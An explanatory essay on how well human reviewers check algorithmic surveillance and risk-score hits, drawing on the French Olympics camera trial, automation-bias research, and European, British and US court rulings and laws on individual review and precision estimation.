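A French law allowed software to analyse live camera images at large events until March 2025, with the 2024 Olympics as the main test. The software alerted an operator when it detected a predefined event, such as a person in a forbidden area or an abandoned bag, and the operator looked at the image. It did not identify anyone. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), a report by the Comité d'évaluation that the law set up, includes these figures from RATP, the Paris transport operator, for the Olympic Games. Each total is the sum of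 RATP's correct and wrong alerts.

| Type of alert | Total | Correct | Wrong | Useful in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Dense crowd | 346 | 305 | 41 | 1 |

About 75% of the alerts were correct, but only 14 of 2,085 (0.7%) were useful. An alert can be correct but useless, for example when the software detects a maintenance worker in a forbidden area on the tracks. At the national railway, SNCF, the software reported 270 abandoned objects during the Olympics. Of these alerts, 168 were wrong, often because the software had classified station furniture, reflections or puddles as bags. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered the other 21 relevant.

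Most of these errors would be obvious to a person looking at the image. Operators could recognize a bench, or see that the "abandoned object" was a homeless man sitting still. Suitcases were harder to judge, because the owner might be standing just outside the camera's view. In Cannes, which tested other software for detecting firearms, people set off alerts by stretching out an arm or scratching their nose.

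The Paris police recorded 431 detections during the Paralympics, of which 45 were false and 55 had practical value. Three of the seven fire alerts were wrong. The police gave up trying to detect people who had fallen over before live use, because the software confused them with objects of similar size.

The trial provides less evidence about the operators. They generally decided whether an alert counted as correct, so the figures can't be used to measure how often they were wrong. The committee wanted staff to test the software by abandoning objects or walking into forbidden areas, but operators rarely measured missed events. France's Sénat found the results too limited and partial to justify either making the system permanent or ending it.

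### When the hit is a prediction

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores. More than 500 participants recruited online read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some also saw a risk score from a learned model. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the model. They also misjudged how accurate their own predictions and the model's were. The score raised their estimates more for black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

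In a larger follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen added decisions about loans and tried several ways of presenting the score. Some improved people's predictions, but none led people to rely on the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what an agency needs a reviewer to do.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with officials among the participants. Participants made a personnel decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, they followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, a pattern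 known as selective adherence.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how long such alertness lasts. The absence of automation bias also doesn't rule out too much trust in the algorithm, because people may trust a human expert too much as well.

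Officials working on real cases sometimes catch wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania where staff saw a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a call. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were more likely to overrule the recommendation in those cases. They had not been told about the fault, but they had spoken to callers and could read the family's records. A reviewer can therefore sometimes catch an error in the data behind a hit, even when the hit is a prediction.

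*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, analysed an experiment in a Wisconsin county in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, but following the algorithm automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made.

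An official may also overrule an accurate score for a good reason. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) that judges in Virginia often departed from a risk assessment tool's recommendations for young defendants. Prediction tools give young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but many judges consider youth a reason for leniency. Such a decision should not be counted as a failure of review, because a judge can accept the prediction and still think a young defendant deserves a lighter punishment.

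### Long queues and rare targets

Reviewing the 10,090 hits in the earlier example, of which 90 were correct, would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. An agency short of staff will be tempted to spend less time on each hit.

During the Cannes film festival, video surveillance software raised 37,194 alarms, and police officers dealt with 25,639 of them. None required an officer on the ground. One officer at a time watched the alarms, day and night. If the system ran throughout the twelve-day festival, an alarm arrived every 28 seconds on average, so the officer could not spend several minutes on each. For later events, the city chose better-placed cameras and raised the alarm threshold. Officers found the results more sensible, though many alarms were still wrong.

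People tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when they have enough time to search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers got used to answering "no" and stopped searching sooner.

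Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many misses of rare targets were hasty key presses. When they let people correct their last answer, the misses fell sharply. However, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe still found many misses in a more realistic baggage search (*Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, 2009). Letting reviewers correct their last answer is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't prevent all of these misses.

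When a model's precision is 0.9%, correct hits are rare, so a tired reviewer is likely to dismiss some of the 90 relevant records. In London, false alerts are rare, so officers may instead accept a wrong match. Similarly, Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found in *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (2014) that people comparing faces missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rarer.

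### What a rejection rate can reveal

Reviewers who make no mistakes would reject 10,000 of the 10,090 hits, or 99.1%. If reviewers reject only half, they approve 5,045 hits, and at least 4,955 of those are wrong, because only 90 hits are correct. An overseer can work this out without opening any records if they know the model's precision.

But a high rejection rate doesn't mean that most of the approved hits are correct. Suppose reviewers approve all 90 correct hits and also 14% of the false ones, the rate at which the Australian passport officers accepted fraudulent photos. They would reject about 85% of all hits, but 1,400 of the 1,490 they approved would be wrong, and precision would have risen only to 6%. In the EU's passenger figures, reviewers dropped about 80% of matches, but we can infer little from that rate alone about how many of the matches they passed on were correct.

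A reviewer who rejects everything without reading it has a rejection rate of 100%, less than one percentage point above a perfect reviewer's rate. The rejection rate can therefore help identify reviewers who approve too much, but it can't distinguish careful reviewers from those who reject everything automatically.

The calculation also needs an estimate of the model's precision that doesn't come from the same reviewers. If an office counts every approved hit as correct, reviewers who approve 95% of hits will make the model appear 95% precise, and their 5% rejection rate will match its apparent error rate. The office needs a more thorough check of a random sample, or seeded cases with known answers.

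Even a reliable estimate of precision would not help much in showing how well London's officers catch errors. Only about one alert in 170 is false, so an officer who approves every alert has almost the same rejection rate as one who catches every mistake.

### Four ways to improve the review

#### Recording a judgement before the score appears

Agencies can reduce automation bias by asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using questions about how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. They compared ordinary AI recommendations with versions in which people had to answer first, wait for the recommendation or request it. Taken together, the modified versions made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations, but people liked those versions less.

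Recording a judgement before seeing the model's output can make reviewers stick to their own mistakes. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists using an AI system. Those who first recorded a provisional diagnosis agreed with the system less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

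In surveillance, hiding the score leaves another problem, because the reviewer still knows that the system selected the item. An agency can hide the selection by mixing hits with records that the model did not flag. Using equal numbers of each would double the review time from 840 hours to about 1,680, but the extra records might also reveal some false negatives.

Agencies can disagree about how much of a model's output to show reviewers. In the French trial, the alert named the type of event but did not mark on the image what had triggered it. According to the Comité d'évaluation, RATP would have liked such a mark, while SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the image without being influenced. A mark would save time in finding an abandoned bag in a crowded hall, but SNCF's caution seems wiser when staff must judge a doubtful gesture.

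#### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer only needs to check the hits that the first approved. In the example with 1,490 approvals, this takes about 124 hours. If the second reviewer also accepts 14% of false hits, and the two make mistakes independently, 196 of the 1,400 wrong approvals remain. If the second reviewer also keeps all 90 correct hits, precision rises from 6% to about 31%.

Real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same hits, because some lookalikes would fool almost anyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from earlier work on software reliability to describe the same problem in AI systems that write and test code. Applied to two reviewers, with a and b as their chances of accepting a given false hit, it is:

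chance that both accept = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if both reviewers are more likely than usual to make mistakes on the same hits. Suppose half of the false hits are easy to recognise and half are hard, and each reviewer accepts 4% of the easy ones and 24% of the hard ones. The average is still 14%, but the chance that both accept a false hit is (0.04² + 0.24²) / 2 = 0.0296. That leaves 296 wrong approvals instead of 196. If the second reviewer copies the first, all 1,400 remain. Ghanem also points out that a person who reads the model's decision before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

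Experiments on face identification support combining people's opinions, as long as they form them separately. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) reproduced the Australian candidate-list task with a database of 17,607 passport photographs. Choosing people who had done well on screening tests improved accuracy only slightly, while statistically combining several people's decisions improved it more.

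#### Setting a minimum time

A minimum time stops reviewers from approving hits faster than anyone could read them. The evidence that time pressure harms face matching is a good reason for such a rule, and in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a set of obstacles that included waiting reduced overreliance. But a minimum time doesn't ensure that reviewers spend it examining the hit. Extra time helps most when reviewers can open another document or look up a fact, and least when the screen contains only a score. Doubling the minimum from five minutes to ten would double the workload, and an agency that didn't hire more staff would have to leave half of its hits unread.

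#### Requiring independent grounds

An agency can also require reviewers to record grounds independent of the score, such as a depositor's six other new accounts, before it acts. Fok and Weld's finding that explanations help when they let people verify an answer supports this rule, as does the hotline study, where staff had information of their own. This evidence is indirect, because neither paper compared review with and without such a rule.

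The rule can fail if the reviewer accepts facts that are common among innocent people. Suppose a reviewer treats frequent foreign travel as grounds for approving a hit, and 90% of the 90 relevant people and 2% of the 10,000 others travel often. The reviewer will approve 81 correct hits and 200 wrong ones. Precision will be about 29%, far better than the 0.9% before review, but most of the people approved will still be innocent. If 20% of the others travel often, the reviewer will approve 2,000 wrong hits and precision will be under 4%. A reviewer who may search through more facts can also more easily find one that seems suspicious.

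The reviewer's grounds also have to include evidence that the model has not already used. If the model selected customers largely because they travel often, nearly all the customers it flags will travel often, innocent or not. A reviewer who records frequent travel as a separate reason counts the same fact twice. The reviewer may not know which facts a learned model used, so a new source, such as a sales contract or a call to the branch, is safer than another field from the same record.

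The rule is hardest to satisfy when a hit is a prediction of what somebody will do. An agency may then be able to act on very few hits. For the rest, it can seek more evidence or accept that the hit alone isn't enough.

### Can a duty to review make a bad system seem acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that most expect people to do things that experiments show they do poorly. He thinks that requirements for human review often do more harm than good. A government can present a flawed system as safe because a person makes the final decision, then blame that person for an error they may have had little chance of noticing.

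Incident reports can leave out the system's role, as one did in the French trial. An operator at SNCF received an alert about a person in a tunnel, confirmed it on live images and sent security staff. The report named the operator but did not mention the software. The Comité d'évaluation considered this reasonable because a human had made the detection. But if the operator had been wrong, someone reading only that report would not have known that the software had prompted the mistake.

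Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the system is considered for approval through a democratic process. This puts the burden of proof on the agency instead of the reviewer.

The experimental evidence may be too pessimistic. Participants recruited online had only a short profile, while the hotline staff in Pennsylvania could draw on calls and family records, and they did catch wrong scores. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, found that at the same hotline the gap between the shares of black and white children selected for investigation was 9 percentage points with the staff's decisions and would have been 20 if the algorithm had decided alone. Removing the staff there because people are generally poor at judging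 risk scores would have been a mistake.

Green's criticism also applies less to hits that a reviewer can check against a fact. A reviewer can usually dismiss a puddle flagged as a suitcase by looking at the camera image, and a passport can clear a man whom the system matched to somebody else. A duty to review can be useful in such cases if the reviewer has time to check the hit and does so before the person suffers much harm.

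Human review may also have value when it isn't very accurate. Someone who loses a job or has an account frozen may want a person to listen to their explanation and take responsibility for the decision. That is a reason to give the reviewer the power to change the result and enough information to answer the complaint. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, which an agency could start to meet by testing its staff on cases with known answers before it puts the system into use.

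## What do courts and laws require of individual review?

When the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the EU's passenger data law, it relied on human reviewers to remove the computers' mistakes but set no standard for how well they must do so. Other courts and legislatures also rely on review. Some require a reason for each hit, some require a reason for each search, and others require only a procedure that a judge has approved in advance.

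### The passenger data judgment

Case C-817/19 began when the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger data law. The country's constitutional court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the EU directive behind that law was valid. On 21 June 2022, the Court of Justice found that the directive seriously interferes with privacy because it subjects everyone who flies to continuous and untargeted surveillance. Such a system is lawful only if it suits its purpose and goes no further than strictly necessary.

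The court accepted that the many false positives made the system less suitable, but did not find it unsuitable, because automated processing had already helped to identify some dangerous passengers. In paragraph 124, it held that, given the error rate, the system's suitability essentially depends on whether the later non-automated check works properly. If reviewers approved whatever the computer sent them, this justification for processing everyone's data would no longer hold.

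The court then considered the criteria that the computer applies, which the directive calls "pre-determined". It concluded from this word that passenger information units may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review (paragraph 194). For example, a program that raised the weight of cash payments overnight because of the previous day's arrests would be applying criteria that nobody had determined in advance.

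In paragraph 195, the court added that with artificial intelligence, it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a particular match. This opacity could make individual review redundant. It could also deprive passengers of an effective remedy, because they would find it hard to challenge a result as discriminatory.

A reviewer who cannot learn the reason for a hit can sometimes still check the conclusion, so calling individual review "redundant" is too strong for those hits. But a passenger who alleges discrimination needs someone to judge the reason.

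### What the reviewer has to do

A man who books a last-minute, one-way flight to his father's funeral and pays in cash meets all three conditions of the passenger rule. Under the judgment, a unit may not send his name to the police for that reason alone. The reviewer must find something that can support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The reviewer must also hold back a match if there is reason to believe the processing led to a discriminatory result. The people who write the criteria must consider exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances.

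Paragraphs 203 to 212 describe how states should organise this work. Each state must ensure its unit has clear and objective review criteria, so that two reviewers would handle the same hit in the same way. The unit must document all processing, including the individual review. If the reviewer's result differs from the computer's, the police and other authorities must give preference to the reviewer's result where applicable. The unit, its data protection officer and the national supervisory authority also need enough staff and equipment for their checks.

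Passengers must also be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. If a passenger does sue, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger may see this material too, unless that would threaten state security.

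The duty to catch discrimination is the hardest for a reviewer to fulfil. The court held that even neutrally worded criteria must not put people with a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin or religion, at a particular disadvantage. A condition about cash payments could do this if it mostly selected migrants. A reviewer who checks one hit at a time would need figures on many passengers to notice that pattern.

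### Does the judgment forbid machine learning?

Commentators read paragraphs 194 and 195 in two ways. On the broad reading, units may not use opaque learned models at all. Patrick Breyer, a politician who campaigns against mass surveillance, takes this view in his press release *Court ruling on passenger data*, which states that no black-box machine learning may assign risk values to passengers. On the narrow reading, the court banned only systems that change their own criteria without human review. An article in Verfassungsblog (2023) roughly follows this reading, describing the ruling as a restriction on machine learning that prohibits certain systems. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* instead emphasizes limits on using self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria.

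Suppose a unit trains a neural network on five years of bookings, fixes its weights, and has a committee test every new version before use. The network cannot modify itself, so the wording of paragraph 194 does not cover it. But nobody can explain why it selected a particular passenger, which is the problem paragraph 195 describes.

The narrow reading fits the text better, because the court probably wouldn't have described self-modifying systems in such detail if it had meant every learned model. But the unit with the fixed network would still have to give its reviewers objective criteria, help passengers understand how the program works, and let a judge examine the grounds for a decision. A unit could meet these duties with a learned model that consists of three readable questions, but probably not with a large neural network. The ruling may therefore effectively ban unreadable models even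 if the narrow reading is right.

Douwe Korff, a scholar of human rights and data protection law, objects more fundamentally, arguing in *Did the PNR judgment address the core issues raised by mass surveillance?* (2023) that the court did not properly confront the main problems of such systems. He has long argued that searching a whole population for very rare criminals will flag far too many innocent people, that biases are built into the profiles, and that those affected can hardly challenge the results. The base-rate formula supports his first point. The court required a human to review the computer's results before they reach the police, which is a good safeguard only if that human is accurate.

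### The German judgment of 2023

Eight months later, in *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, ruled on a much more open kind of search. The case concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the police to connect separate databases and analyse them together. Hamburg had not yet used its law. Hesse had bought the program Gotham from the American company Palantir and ran it as hessenDATA.

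At the hearing, the Hessian interior ministry said 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Police used it to avert a danger in some 2,000 of these cases and to take precautions against future crimes in the other 12,000. The program drew on case files that also cover witnesses, people who file complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. The ministry told the judges that nobody in those files was "uninvolved" as the police use the term.

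The court did not object to automated analysis as such. It held that the seriousness of the interference depends on which data the police use and how they analyse them:

| What the software does | How serious the interference is |
|---|---|
| Looks up a person's details in existing files | Tends to be less serious |
| Identifies dangerous places instead of people | Generally less serious |
| Looks for statistical anomalies without a search term from a known case | More serious |
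| Rates how dangerous a particular person is | Particularly serious |
| Refines or creates its own profiles by learning | Can be particularly serious, depending on the use |

If the interference is serious, the police need at least an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or liberty. To establish such a danger, they need specific facts about what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and who may be involved; general experience of how criminals behave is not enough.

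A legislature that wants to let the police search earlier has to make the interference much less serious by restricting both the data and the methods. The statute itself must then explicitly exclude self-learning systems. It isn't enough for the police to configure the software to make only simple comparisons, because they could later change the settings without asking parliament.

This differs from the passenger data ruling, although the German judges cite its paragraph 195 on how hard such systems are to scrutinise. Under the German ruling, the police may still be able to use self-learning systems once an identifiable danger exists, if special procedural safeguards make up for the weaker scrutiny. The court did not decide what those safeguards should be. It also noted that rigidly programmed software can be too complex for its users to check, which supports judging a system by whether people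 can read its criteria rather than by whether it learned them.

The court rejected both state laws because they allowed precautionary analysis without a sufficient threshold. It declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep using its own under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest. According to the ministry's figures, about 86% of the uses of hessenDATA fell under the rejected power.

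### Random checks and written reasons

People rarely find out that the police have analysed their data, so few of them sue, and judges get little opportunity to correct the rules. The German court therefore wanted strong administrative oversight. Because there may be thousands of analyses a year, the court allowed inspectors to check them at random, and it let the legislature divide the work between independent data protection officers and officers inside the police.

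For these checks to work, the police must write down in each case why they are analysing certain datasets to prevent certain crimes. An inspector who draws 200 of the 14,000 cases at random can then read a justification for each. If the police wrote reasons only for cases they expected to be controversial, most of the sampled cases would have none.

But this reason only explains why the officer ran the search. "We are looking for contacts of a man who threatened to blow up a synagogue" is a good reason to open the program, but it does not explain why the program put the man's former neighbour at the top of the list. An inspector could approve all 200 justifications without learning whether the results were correct. The court saw part of this problem, and observed that complex software may call for a statutory duty to monitor its performance over time.

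### New police laws in Germany

German legislators have since given the police more powers of this kind. Jennissen (2026), a critic of the expansion writing in *KI für alle*, identifies four powers that appear in some form in almost all recent police laws and drafts: software that monitors behaviour in public, real-time biometric identification, comparison of biometric data with the internet, and complex automated data analysis.

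A new Federal Police Act contains the first two. n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed it on 25 September 2026, at the second attempt. CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026) says that the act came into force on 28 October and that the governing coalition had added the powers for pattern recognition and live face recognition at the last minute. The act also strengthens oversight. The federal data protection commissioner must regularly inspect covert measures and can order remedies for violations, and the government must report on those measures every two years.

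The Deutscher Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) summarises three further federal bills on automated data analysis. One would let investigators search across separate police databases, including data collected to prevent crime. It would also let them compare a suspect's or witness's face with pictures on the internet. This comparison would require suspicion of a significant offence, normally an order from a prosecutor, and immediate deletion of data that gave no concrete lead. The Bundestag first debated the bills on 8 July 2026. On 20 October, its *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned.

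The Deutscher Bundestag reports that the experts' views at a committee hearing on 21 September ranged from approval to complete rejection. The journalist Chris Köver (2026) gives more weight to the critics in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reporting that experts considered the powers far too broad and warned of legal uncertainty.

Two articles criticized legislators in the weeks before the hearing. The 2023 judgment had shown the legislature in detail how to make data analysis less intrusive, for instance by restricting the data. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it incomprehensible that legislators have made so little use of this guidance. In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) argues that the federal bills leave several questions unanswered, including human control. If she is right, an officer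 could receive a list of suspicious people under these laws with no rule about what to check before acting on it.

The constitutional court will probably have to rule again. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights litigation group whose 2023 challenge succeeded, has filed several complaints against state police laws. In the interview *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*, its lawyer Franziska Görlitz explains that the group can sometimes challenge a statute directly, without first going through the lower courts, because people often never learn of secret surveillance that affects them and cannot reasonably wait for a decision to contest. Police in four German states currently use Palantir's software for automated analysis.

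### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves, whether or not their criteria stay fixed. Many of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in policing, migration and border control. Pfeffer (2026) argues in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police data analysis tools regularly fall into this category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

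These duties describe a capable reviewer but do not ensure that an agency has one. A developer can use the manual to warn users about automation bias, but a radiologist who has read the warning may still follow a wrong suggestion. The act does not set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a watchlist, the act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anybody acts on it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who copies the first removes no errors. The act's preamble suggests that recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough, but such a record would not show whether the second person had already seen the first one's answer.

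The exception to this rule is wide. The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities have the most power over the people they identify in these fields. Some exception is understandable, because an officer with a live alert may have only seconds before the person disappears, but a state could also use this one for searches through old photographs, which are less urgent.

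The act also bans using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. This exception comes close to requiring independent grounds, although it governs the use of the system rather than the review of each hit.

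Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to have the agency explain the high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law may restrict this right, and police secrecy is an obvious reason to do so. An agency could also answer truthfully without knowing why the model produced the score. For example, it could say, "The program ranked your deposit as suspicious, and our analyst then found six other accounts," which describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

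Even this right might not help the holder of the €9,400 deposit. The act's preamble states that systems used for administrative work by financial intelligence units, the government offices that analyse reports of money laundering, should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The stricter duties therefore depend on whether the office is using its model for administrative analysis or a criminal investigation, even if the same analyst sees the same output in both cases.

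Most agencies have more time to prepare than the original act gave them. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to police and border systems.

Intelligence agencies are largely outside the act because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. If the police later use the same program to investigate burglaries, the exclusion does not cover that use.

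### When a score counts as a decision

An agency may claim that a person makes each decision and uses the computer's output only as advice. The Court of Justice considered a similar claim in two credit-scoring cases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights against decisions based solely on automated processing.

In the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, a lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. It reasoned that otherwise the customer could get an explanation from neither company, since the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and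 SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

The ruling makes it harder to claim that a person made an automated decision just because a person signed it. Suppose a bank's analysts receive 10,000 scores and follow 9,900 of them without opening the file. Under the court's reasoning, a customer could argue that the decision was made when the program calculated the score. The court did not set a percentage above which reliance on scores counts as strong, so the law is less clear when an analyst follows most scores but properly examines the files first.

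The second case, C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, and the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every computing step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

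The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. In such a counterfactual explanation, the company could still leave out an embarrassing change, such as a different postcode. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must submit them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right and could also check for such omissions.

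The GDPR does not cover police work on crime, which falls under a separate EU directive. That directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a suspect could try to use the SCHUFA argument against a police score. But a hit that only causes an officer to open a file may not affect the person seriously enough for the rule to apply.

### Bulk interception in Strasbourg and Britain

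The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's court, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention binds 46 states, including Britain, and the court can examine surveillance done for national security. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided on 25 May 2021, it considered the system that GCHQ used to select messages from internet cables.

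The judges accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk. They divided the process into four stages: collecting the communications, applying selectors, having analysts examine the selected material, and keeping or sharing the results. In their view, the interference with privacy grows with each stage, so a state needs safeguards throughout the process. An independent body must authorise the interception at the start, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent supervisors must be able to check the operation while it runs and after it ends.

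Britain's earlier law violated the convention in three respects. A minister, rather than an independent body, authorised the interception. The warrant applications did not state the categories of selectors that GCHQ would use. GCHQ also did not need prior internal approval to use selectors linked to identifiable individuals, such as a person's email address. The court wanted the agency to record a justification for every such selector and have someone check it separately and objectively before using the selector.

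These safeguards suit written search rules, because a supervisor can read the selectors in advance. If GCHQ instead used a learned model to score every message on a cable, there would be no address to approve, and the category of selectors might be no more informative than "messages similar to those of known terrorists". The extra protection for selectors linked to individuals would not apply, because the model would not start from anyone's identifier. Picking out a previously unknown person could therefore involve less prior review than searching for a known suspect. The court did not have to decide such a case.

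Britain had already replaced the law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which a minister issues a bulk interception warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The warrant lists operational purposes, and staff may select material for examination only if doing so serves one of those purposes and is necessary and proportionate in the circumstances. They generally need a further, targeted warrant to select the content of messages sent by somebody known to be in the British Islands. An analyst must be able to justify choosing to read a message, but the act does not require the agency to be able to explain how a model ranked the available messages.

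British judges have been sceptical of human review as a substitute for testing. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the force's use of live face recognition. Public bodies have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone intervened. The judges replied that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying faces, and that the check did not fulfil the duty. Checking matches one by one does not reveal bias, because bias shows up in rates across many matches.

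A later British statute, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, addresses perfunctory review by treating a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. Courts will have to work out what "meaningful" requires. An obvious minimum is that the reviewer could have reached a different result and had the information and time to do so.

### Section 702 in the United States

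American law involves judges less in individual decisions. For surveillance of foreigners abroad under Section 702, the government submits its plans to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, normally once a year. The court approves the categories of intelligence the government wants to collect and the written procedures for choosing targets, limiting the use of data about Americans, and searching the collected material. It does not approve the individual targets, who number more than 200,000 a year.

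An analyst makes that choice, and must reasonably believe that the target is a foreigner outside the United States and expect the target's communications to contain foreign intelligence. The agency records the grounds, and officials from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence inspect targeting decisions afterwards. No court issues individual warrants for these targets, who almost never learn of the decision. The arrangement is closer to the German model of written reasons and later checks than to the EU's passenger system, with its review of every match.

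Congress tightened the rules for searches about Americans in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024. Staff of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) generally need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching Section 702 data with an American's name or other identifier, and must record the facts that justify the search. The act extended Section 702 only until April 2026. Certifications that the court approved before the expiry date can continue for the rest of their term, so collection may continue after that date.

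The rules on searches don't clearly cover learned models. The statute defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications from the stored data. An analyst who types a name into a search box has clearly made a query. It is less clear whether a program makes one when it reads all the stored messages without a search term and ranks them by how suspicious they seem. If it doesn't, the duty to record a justification might not apply, even though the program has examined far more messages than the analyst would have.

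A 2026 proposal would make human observability the test for automated steps. This test would easily cover the ten messages at the top of an analyst's screen, but it would be harder to apply to the millions that a program ranked too low for anyone to open.

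## What can aggregate statistics show, and what can they not show about one decision?

When nobody can say why a program picked out a record, an inspector can still measure how often the program is right. An agency can estimate precision fairly easily by checking some of the hits. Recall is much harder to estimate, and even a good figure for either does not show whether a particular hit is correct.

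### Precision from a sample of hits

Suppose the money-laundering office's model flagged 8,000 deposits last year. The office draws 200 of them at random and has its best investigators examine each one thoroughly. They find laundering in 150, so the estimated precision is 75%. Another 200 deposits would have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval shows how much this luck could matter. The usual 95% interval is:

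precision ± 1.96 × √(precision × (1 − precision) / n)

Here n is the number of hits in the sample. The result is 0.75 ± 0.06, or 69% to 81%. If the office repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true precision. Halving the interval's width requires a sample four times as large. The total number of hits hardly affects the width, so a sample of 200 would work almost as well for 8 million flagged deposits.

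The interval accounts only for chance variation in which files end up in the sample. It does not account for investigators who misjudge deposits, or for an office that picks the 200 thickest files because they are easiest to assess.

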